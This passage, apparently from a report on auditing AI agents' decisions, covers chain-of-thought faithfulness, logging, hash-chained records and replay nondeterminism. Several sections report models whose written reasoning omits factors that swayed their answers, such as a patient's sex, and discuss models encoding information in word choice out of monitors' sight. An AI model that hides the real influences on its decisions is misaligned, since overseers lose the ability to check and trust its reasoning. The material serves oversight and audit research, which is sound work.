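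The exact rates depend on the judge, as they do for citations. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method rated 69.7% of the reasoning texts as faithful and another rated 82.6%. The two disagreed most over hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. These tests also tend to penalise only omissions, so a model that mentioned every cue, whether or not it affected the answer, would score very well on them, but would get 0.50 on Zhou and colleagues' balanced accuracy.

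*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks, without any artificial hints planted in the questions. One sign of this is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and writes a different argument for each. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful, but not completely.

Results for a more recent model are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether a controlled change to the prompt influenced the answer. In one test with health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like a rationale independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in that test mentioned using the added information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6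 Sol. Overall, Astra's reasoning was less informative to the second model than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. In both models, longer reasoning was generally more informative.

A hint test also catches only some kinds of unfaithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes rationalisation, which hint tests detect, from two other failures. A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words. Researchers look for this by rewording the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra encodes information this way.

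### When the task can't be done without writing

A reasonable objection to most hint tests is that a model can usually answer a multiple-choice question, or copy a hint, without writing any reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the reasoning it does write omits things. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this changes when the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer, because the computation then has to happen in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Emmons and colleagues' experiments, a monitor reading such reasoning detected nearly everything it was meant to detect.

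Bürger and colleagues tested this on problems that models could not solve without reasoning, including the diagnosis of thyroid conditions from 22 patient attributes. To count a case, they required the model's probability of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning to be below 1%. They then sampled 1,000 responses with an attribute, such as the patient's sex, and 1,000 without it. If the model is correct at rate p₁ with the attribute and p₀ without it, the share of correct responses that depended on the attribute is at least

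R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is correct 500 times out of 1,000 when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 400 times when it doesn't. Then R is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. If the written reasoning uses the patient's sex as a reason in only 2% of the correct responses, it omits most of the influence.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never included either as a reason for the diagnosis. It often began with a copy of the attribute list, but the judge didn't count that as using the attributes.

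To test whether the attribute affected only the final choice, the researchers took reasoning written without the attribute, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the attribute just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from the attribute changing how the reasoning developed, even though the reasoning never cited it as a reason.

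These results come from models with at most 31 billion parameters. The method measures influence across many responses, so it can't identify which diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. It seems fair for good reasoning to leave out a minor clinical detail that changes the answer in one case in five, but much less fair to leave out a loan applicant's surname that has the same effect.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the model needs to write about the factor itself, not just the task. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become informative when handling the factor itself takes many consecutive steps, and they think Emmons and colleagues probably tested such cases. The bank's agent might have to write out its work to total a customer's deposits across several accounts and check the dates, and a log of that reasoning would probably show any arithmetic error.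 But a preference against certain surnames requires no written steps, and it could influence every step without the name appearing again.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problems that models could solve half the time without writing out their reasoning. According to OpenAI, the estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

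### Rationales in a log

Firms that log reasoning often can't get the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that no display setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, Claude 5 and later models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt when a conversation continues. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

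OpenAI has a similar policy. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, explains that users see only summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do expose the raw text, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the company's hosted models won't for the time being. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyberattack tasks in the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

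A field labelled "reasoning" in the bank's log might contain the model's own text, another model's summary of it, or nothing. A summary adds a second point at which an influence can be lost. The reasoning may not mention the surname, or the summary may omit a mention that was there. The bank should at least record which kind of text it stored. If it stores only the final answer, it may be keeping the part where several of these models were least likely to mention an influence.

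The bank could instead prompt the agent to write its reasoning in the visible answer, as FINOS's Tier 2 seems to require. This may fail with some recent Claude models, which Anthropic warns might refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the response. Asking for a short justification of the decision is presumably fine, but the justification would be a new text written for the reader, which the compliance officer can't compare with the hidden reasoning.

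Developers have reasons for hiding the text. Competitors could train models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving raw, unsummarised reasoning to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such access would help outsiders measure how faithful a model's reasoning generally is, but a bank's compliance officer would probably not qualify for it.

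The officer can still test the claims in a logged rationale by rerunning the agent, as with the bank's claim about the age of the florist's account. The tests also need to cover factors the rationale omits, such as the florist's surname, and the log won't show which ones to try. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of rerun alongside self-reports in high-stakes settings. Their test needs four extra answers for each decision with a single piece of information, and more for decisions with more pieces, so a bank might reserve it for disputed decisions and a random sample of the rest.

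## What a stored record of a decision can prove

To rerun the florist's alert, the compliance officer needs to know exactly what the agent received the first time and what it did next. The record should contain this, but harnesses differ in what they store, and an outsider usually has no independent evidence that the record is complete and accurate.

### What the record has to contain

A reviewer who wasn't there needs at least the following.

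| Stored item | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Full input to every model call | What text the model received, including hidden instructions |
| Model name and version | Whether the model available today is the one that decided |
| Settings, such as temperature, seed and tool definitions | How much chance was involved, and which tools the model could have called |
| Tool arguments and results | Which customer the agent looked up, and what came back |
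| Errors | Whether an empty result means "nothing found" or "the search failed" |
| Retries | How many replies the harness discarded before it kept one |
| The raw output and the parser's reading of it | Whether the stored decision matches what the model wrote |

The parser is the code that turns the model's text into a decision the bank's systems can act on. Suppose the model writes "I see no reason to escalate" and the parser, which looks for the word "escalate", stores an escalation. If the record contains only the parser's result, the officer will look for the model's reasons for a decision it never made. Retries can also mislead. If the harness rejects two replies of "dismiss" because of their format and accepts a third reply of "escalate", the decision will look clear to an officer who sees only the third.

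The full input is often much longer than the question and the retrieved documents. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a tool for experiments on agents that stores everything the harness assembles before each model call. Hagar used it to test six models on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with fixed search results. In some runs, a hidden message before the question stated that the user liked to read a particular publisher. This message made the publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A record of only the question, the search results and the answer would omit the message that caused the change.

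A record can also contain text that the model never received. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that coding agents leave behind, found seven cases in which the harness cline stored a tool's full output but cut it to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model. If the bank's harness did this with a long policy, the officer might find an exception on the last page and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

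A provider can change the model behind a name, so the name alone does not establish which model produced the output. TRACE therefore stores both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported.

Records designed for debugging may lack other information an auditor needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including the influence of retrieved information on decisions. But while a harness can record tool calls directly, it can only store the model's own account of that influence, which is often wrong.

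### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a text. If anyone changes a single character, the program computes a different hash, and with a good method such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that links its entries in a chain:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

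The auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones. If somebody has edited the entry for the policy search, its hash no longer matches. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute that hash and every later one.

Someone who controls the whole file can do that, so the auditor also needs a copy of the latest hash from a source outside the bank, such as a public timestamping service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail logs, whose integrity checks require trusting Amazon and so don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key signed the entries.

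None of this shows that the text was true when the harness wrote it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a stored hash can support a claim that a record existed and hasn't changed, but doesn't by itself prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is correct. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a coding harness, aider, write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

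Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a more general limit. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both histories. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same result for both, so it can't reliably confirm the claim.

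Confirming the claim that an agent sends only approved emails requires a record that the agent and its operators don't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through. A single email from the agent in that log refutes the claim if a complete list of approvals has no match. When the list is incomplete, Zhao recommends the verdict "undecidable", because an approval missing from the list may still have happened. Zhao also notes that the AI Act's logging duty does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A bank that claims its agent always consults the current policy could compare the agent's log with the policy database's access log, provided that a different team keeps the database's log.

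### Reading a record that only the harness wrote

Few agent developers appear to provide an independent record. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log designed so that nobody changes earlier entries, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log. The researchers used a language model to make these judgments and required it to quote the relevant code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit.

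The researchers then tested what a reader can learn from such records. Five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, which produced 140 records. Three models read each record along with the output of a failing test from before the run and the code changes at the end, both of which came from outside the harness. The models had to name the fault that the agent had worked on and quote their evidence. They also labelled each quotation as corroborated if it rested on something other than the agent's own words, and as uncorroborated otherwise. Software checked these labels by finding who wrote each passage. In a separate test, the models read altered and unaltered copies of 115 records and judged whether each copy was altered.

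| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence actually corroborated | Overestimate of that share | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |

Given only the final code, the models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs, so the records were clearly useful. But the readers judged poorly how much independent support their answers had. The definition of corroboration was also lenient, because it included tool results that the harness had copied into its own record. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from the two outside items.

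Gemini flagged the largest number of altered copies, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones. The compliance officer would probably have the same difficulty. A sentence in the file such as "I checked the customer's profile" is the agent's own account, and the profile stored below it is only as reliable as the harness that copied it.

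### Comparing the record with an independent log

Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness. It stored every request to the model, every reply, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared the record with this log to find omitted text, which appears only in the log, and invented or changed text, which appears only in the record.

The strictest test used 84 runs of GPT-5.5 in three of the harnesses, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of these records existed. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of the 84 unaltered ones. The software also flagged all 199 unaltered records from this test and an earlier one when the researchers paired each with the log of a different run, so the lack of false alarms wasn't simply due to lax rules.

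The earlier test caught 109 of 115 altered records. With only the exemptions chosen in advance, the software also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. This fell to 1 after the researchers added exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, but they added some of these after reading the same records, so the false-alarm rate is harder to interpret.

An independent log of the model's traffic can still contain false information. In 11 runs, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record, so the traffic log contained the same false result. The researchers caught all 11 cases because the log of programs had stored the test's actual exit code. The traffic log is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. For the 84 runs, the researchers compared the traffic log with OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found no differences,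 but an auditor might not be able to get such copies from every provider.

The overhead of independent logging seems manageable. The log needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, though the researchers' simple storage method used 2.78 times as much. Logging delayed each model call by about a millisecond. This evidence comes from programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and a bank's agent might have connections that are harder to monitor.

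### Gaps that nobody planted

The comparison also found tool calls missing from records that nobody had altered. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it didn't accept. In all, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing, across 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues don't count these as false alarms, because the calls really were missing.

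The model received the rejections as part of the input for its next step, but the saved record omits them, so a reader sees a different input from the one the model continued from. Suppose the bank's agent asks for the florist's profile and her previous alerts in the same reply, the harness rejects this, and the agent then asks only for the profile. In the saved file, the agent would appear never to have considered looking at previous alerts.

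The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was misleading.

### Finding the evidence again

A complete record may still be hard to use. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuantHarness, a harness for agents that write and test trading strategies. It stores and links the files from each stage of the work. The researchers gave a GPT-5.5 auditor 44 such records in three forms and asked it to find specific items of evidence. They then tried to replay each decision to accept or block a strategy, using only what the auditor had found.

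| Form of the record | Required evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organized files | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganized | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The contrast between 44 and 0 exaggerates the effect of organization alone. The auditor had twelve lookups per record to find more than twenty kinds of item, and only in the organized form could it fetch several kinds in one lookup. A replay also failed if any required item was missing. The unorganized form contained the same files, so a person with no limit on lookups might have replayed many of the decisions. The result is good evidence that labels and links save an auditor work, but weaker evidence that a decision can't be replayed without them.

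In the replay, the software reran the strategy's checks and its simulated trading on past market data, then worked out again whether the system should have accepted the strategy. It used the saved recommendation from the language model that had reviewed the strategy, rather than rerunning the model. So 44 of 44 is no evidence that the model would make the same recommendation again.

Hashes worked well in a related test by Mao and colleagues, who changed the strategy's code after approval in 14 cases. Comparing the hash of the approved code with that of the code about to be accepted caught all 14 changes, which the system accepted when it ran without this check. Hashes suited this test because the check only had to determine whether two files were identical.

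### Complete records and privacy

The details that make a record useful to the officer also make it sensitive. A complete log may contain the full task, the model's reasoning and customers' personal data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns. Protecting the log against tampering adds to the risk. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) notes that deleting an entry breaks the hash chain, so any personal data in the log stays there for as long as the bank keeps the log.

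One solution is to keep the personal text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the florist's profile without breaking the chain, but afterwards nobody can read what the agent saw. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of its prompts and responses. With such a log, an auditor can confirm that a prompt someone supplies is the original, but can't recover a lost one. Hashing also doesn't reliably hide short values, because anyone can hash every possible account number and look for a match.

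Another option is to remove identifying details before sharing the record. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using simulated data-processing jobs with invented customers. Some jobs had faults, such as returning the wrong customer's data. A diagnostic program read each job's record and proposed a repair. With full records, it got the right output in all 210 faulty cases. Redaction that searched for patterns such as email addresses cut this to 140, because the program could no longer tell whether the data belonged to the right customer. Other software could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 redacted records, because identifiers remained in places such as transaction keys and encoded messages.

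Two alternatives kept all 210 repairs. One replaced the names with statements such as "no row belongs to the requested customer". The other used pseudonyms that stayed the same within a run. The matching software identified nobody from either, although the researchers had designed the pseudonyms around the same identifier formats that the software searched for. Someone who already knew how many rows each customer had could still use the row counts to identify the right customer in 97 of 240 records. Removing seven counters from the version with statements prevented this and preserved the repairs.

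These methods work when the reviewer knows in advance which comparison matters. They are less suitable for finding out whether the florist's surname affected the decision. If the bank replaces her name with a pseudonym in its only copy, the officer can no longer give the agent the original input, so cannot test the surname's effect. To allow that test, the bank would have to keep the original under restricted access and share the reduced version more widely.

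### What playback establishes

If the record is sound, playback establishes the order of the recorded events and what information was available at each step, which can rule out some explanations. If the florist's profile arrived only after the model had written "escalate", the profile can't have caused the decision. If section 4.2 never entered the model's input, the agent can't have taken the rule from it during that run, though it might have learned a similar rule in training.

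Ruling something out in this way requires a complete record, because the missing text could have been in a reply or message that the harness didn't save. Showing that section 4.2 did reach the model requires only one true entry, even if the rest of the record has gaps.

In the florist's file, section 4.2 and the profile both arrived before the decision. The order of events would be the same whether the agent used one of them, both or neither.

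## Running the same decision again

A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs for several ordinary reasons. If the compliance officer has a complete record of the florist's alert, sends the same input to the same model, and gets "dismiss" instead of the original decision, the mismatch alone does not show that the record is false.

### Sampling, settings and surroundings

The simplest reason is random sampling. A temperature of zero removes it, so in theory the answer should then repeat.

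The temperature in a record may not be the one the model used. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, developers can set a temperature without causing an error, but it has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a small test of this, in which DeepSeek-R1 received the same prompt twice at a nominal temperature of zero. The final answers had the same value, but the derivations differed token by token, and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens. In Khatchadourian's study of financial agents, the requests to Anthropic's models left the temperature out while the logs recorded it as zero, so a replay that set it to zero to match the log would have changed the experiment.

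Tools can also introduce variation. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing code. They executed the stored code again, so no model had to write anything new. Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs gave the same printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. Most of this 26-run difference was due to the printed output. When they compared only the database changes and test results, the difference shrank to four runs, with one result unknown.

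### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Even with the same model, the same hardware and a true temperature of zero, answers can differ because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 each time

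1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240

Real computers keep more digits, but the way numbers are grouped in a sum can still change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A language model's layers consist largely of long sums, so the order of addition affects every score. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in order mainly to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide each sum differently depending on the batch size. A kernel can give each core whole sums to do when there are many requests, but when there are few, it may split one sum across several cores and then combine the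 parts, which changes the order of addition. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bitwise identical every time, which is evidence against the common theory that the order varies because a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times.

The last digits of the scores for the florist's alert may therefore depend on how many other users' requests reached the server at the same moment. The bank's harness can't record that number, because only the server's operator knows it.

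Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the kernels with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

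Rounding changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and found that one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead. A default kernel on one type of GPU caused that shift with only one request in the batch, so batching isn't the only cause. After the first difference, the texts tend to diverge because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other traffic. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most answers diverged again almost immediately after it.

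The wording of an output can change without changing the decision. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the model's tool call in 2 of 188 queries. A rate of about 1% may be tolerable for one short request, but an agent that reviews an alert might make ten such calls. Models that write out long reasoning are probably at greater risk. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in the reasoning can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. It also reports that the number and type of GPUs can change the output, so moving the model to new machines can alter its answers just as a busy server can.

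### What deterministic modes cost

Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes whose kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These modes are slower because they give up some of the methods that make batching fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42, which is 61.5% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's mode. That mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can repeat at temperatures above zero.

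Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens the server processes per second, by 24 to 36%. This is roughly consistent with LMSYS's figure, since taking 34% longer means processing about 26% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown can be worse when only some users need determinism. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

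Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in fixed-size groups, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the software discards it and everything after it and continues from the recomputed version. Only requests that need determinism go through this check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. Qi and colleagues instead keep the batch size and the layout of the protected request fixed. This added less than 1% to the response time compared with ordinary batching, but their guarantee doesn't hold if the batch size changes.

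A bank that runs its own model could therefore make its answers repeatable for the decisions it may have to defend. This is usually not an option with a rented model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that commercial providers currently don't guarantee determinism, and quotes Anthropic's warning that even at temperature zero, "results will not be fully deterministic".

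### Where deterministic modes still differ

Besides varying the batch, the software can process a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and it can reuse stored results when two prompts begin with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the system as a whole. With a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator must always give bitwise identical scores for every output token.

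In September 2026 the researchers tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, when both programs used the same type of attention kernel. Vosti is the researchers' own serving program.

| What varied between runs | vLLM, standard | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, deterministic | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
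| Prompt processed whole or in chunks | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Answer generated, or fed back in as input | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Stored results reused or computed afresh | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The results depended heavily on the model. With Llama3.1-8B and the same kernel type, both deterministic modes matched in every comparison. A mismatch means only that the scores differed somewhere, and many such differences would not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily regard the mismatches as bugs, since the modes' developers mainly aimed to remove the effect of batching. Still, an auditor who reads "deterministic mode: on" in a record shouldn't assume that a rerun must match.

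The issue in the third row affects methods such as ContextCite, which score an existing answer instead of generating a new one. The probabilities they use may not exactly match those the model computed when it wrote the answer.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and its developers proved by computer that it meets their definition, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components. The guarantee covers one fixed configuration on a single GPU. An auditor using it to rerun a two-year-old decision would need the same model weights, software versions and type of hardware, so the bank would have to keep all of these as well as the record.

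### What counts as the same result

Demanding that every bit match is too strict for most purposes, but comparing only the decisions can miss differences in the lookups behind them. Khatchadourian's framework, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), therefore compares runs at several levels. Applied to the bank, they could reveal these differences:

| What is compared | A difference it could reveal |
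|---|---|
| Decision | The agent dismisses an alert it previously escalated |
| Set of tool names | It checks a sanctions list in only one of the runs |
| Sequence of tool names | It looks up the profile before the policy, or twice |
| Names and arguments | It looks up a different customer |
| Names, arguments and results | The same lookup returns an updated profile |

Two runs that match on one row of the tool comparisons also match on the tool rows above it. Decisions don't follow this order, because runs with the same lookups can reach different decisions.

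Khatchadourian measures repetition by unanimity. A case counts only if all k of its runs agree:

unanimity = number of cases in which all k runs match / number of cases

This makes the number of runs important. Suppose an agent answers "escalate" with probability 0.9 and "dismiss" with probability 0.1, independently each time. The runs are unanimous if they all give the first answer or all give the second, which has a probability of

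0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

The probability that all runs agree is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%, for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is equally stable in both tests, but eight runs give it more chances to differ.

The study used 2,957 recorded runs of two invented tasks. In one, an agent assessed transaction alerts much like the florist's. In the other, called DataOps, it decided whether to fix, escalate or quarantine faulty financial data. Models on the researcher's own machines ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran it three times. On DataOps, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS 20B both scored 84% on decision unanimity. But Sonnet's score is probably inflated relative to GPT-OSS's, because it comes from three runs per case instead of eight. If every case had behaved like the agent in the formula, 84% over three runs would correspond to about 63% over eight.

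Sonnet repeated its sequence of tool names in only 26% of the DataOps cases. Some of this variation is harmless, such as looking up two independent facts in the opposite order. But in 44% of the cases even the set of tools changed. For one record with a negative trade price, Sonnet chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool for escalating to a human in only one of them.

On the transaction alerts, GPT-OSS repeated its tool sequence in 92% of cases and its decision in 86%. In three cases the decision changed even though the tool names stayed the same, so comparing only the lookups would have missed the change.

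The decision figures may include defaults that the parser stored when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output. The default was "investigate" for the alerts and "quarantine" for DataOps, so an agent that wrote unreadable output every time would have scored 100%. The logs don't show when the parser used a default, so Sonnet's three matching decisions on the negative price might have come from the parser.

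### Newer models and fuller records

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study, fixed this problem and also recorded arguments and results. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran the same 100 cases three times. The study used a more lenient measure, the share of runs that gave the most common result. If two of three runs agree, the case scores 67% instead of 0, and no case can score below 33%.

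| Share of runs with the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequence of tool names | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full sequence of tool calls varied in about two thirds of cases. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. But in the first run, it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing. In the other two runs, the search returned a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. The decision may therefore have rested on precedent in only those two runs.

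The bottom row also includes trivial differences. Sonnet had to give a reason when it called the escalation tool, and changing a single word of that reason made the sequence count as different. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often the agents acted differently in a way that mattered.

Agents do not have to vary this much. In a separate test, two smaller models each had to call the same four tools in every case. They repeated the decision, the final text and the required calls, with arguments and results, in all 99 cases with usable records. A bank that wants repeatable behaviour could give its agent fewer choices, but this would also prevent useful extra checks.

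### Hosted models and products

These studies reran decisions under conditions that the researchers largely controlled. An auditor who comes back months later may find that the provider has retired or changed the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats a later call to a hosted model as a new experiment and doesn't promise to reproduce the original. Its "exact" replay mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record has a fixed software environment and a seed for every call. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time, because rerunning the model doesn't dependably show what it did before.

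In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT's website the same questions up to 28 times under four model settings between March and July 2026. OpenAI withdrew two of the settings before they could finish, so they covered only 30 and 32 questions under those settings instead of 80. In two sessions, the website switched to a fallback model without notice after 14 and 16 successful runs. Someone who hadn't checked which model was answering would have attributed the resulting differences to chance.

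The web pages that ChatGPT retrieved also varied widely. In the two settings with complete data, any two runs of the same question shared only about 30% of their combined pages. More than 40% of the pages appeared in just one run out of 20.

The researchers then tried to reproduce ChatGPT's citations outside ChatGPT. They sent the 80 questions to comparable models 20 times each through OpenAI's developer API and collected five pages of Google results for each question. Together, the API and Google results included only 26 to 28% of the web addresses that ChatGPT had cited at least once, and about half of the websites it had cited. The study also counted some supporting pages that ChatGPT doesn't display separately, so the figures don't cover only the citations a user sees.

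Part of this shortfall must come from ordinary variation between runs, since ChatGPT doesn't reproduce its own searches well either. A fair test therefore compares the rerun with the original and the original with itself. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports both comparisons for 651 questions sent again to small OpenAI and Google models through their APIs. Of the pages cited in the reruns, 59% had also been cited in the last 14 days of the original collection. The collection's own repeat rate was 65%, so in this case the API came close to the best one could expect.

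Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared ChatGPT's website with the API for the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, within a single week. With web search on, two runs through the same interface gave different answers to 13 to 14% of questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. A website run and an API run differed on 16%, so switching interfaces added little variation in answers. But only 4% of the web addresses cited across three runs appeared in both the website's and the API's citations.

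The difference between an API and its product varies by company. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4-mini cited 31 websites through the API in the entire study, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. One reason is that the model searched the web for only half of the API requests. Google's and Perplexity's APIs were much closer to their products. Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 457 English-language sites through the API, compared with 468 for Google's AI Overviews.

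If the bank's agent calls the model through an API, the auditor can at least use the same interface. But if an employee pasted the florist's alert into ChatGPT's website, a rerun through the API would test a different system, with different hidden instructions and probably different sources.

### From repetition to explanation

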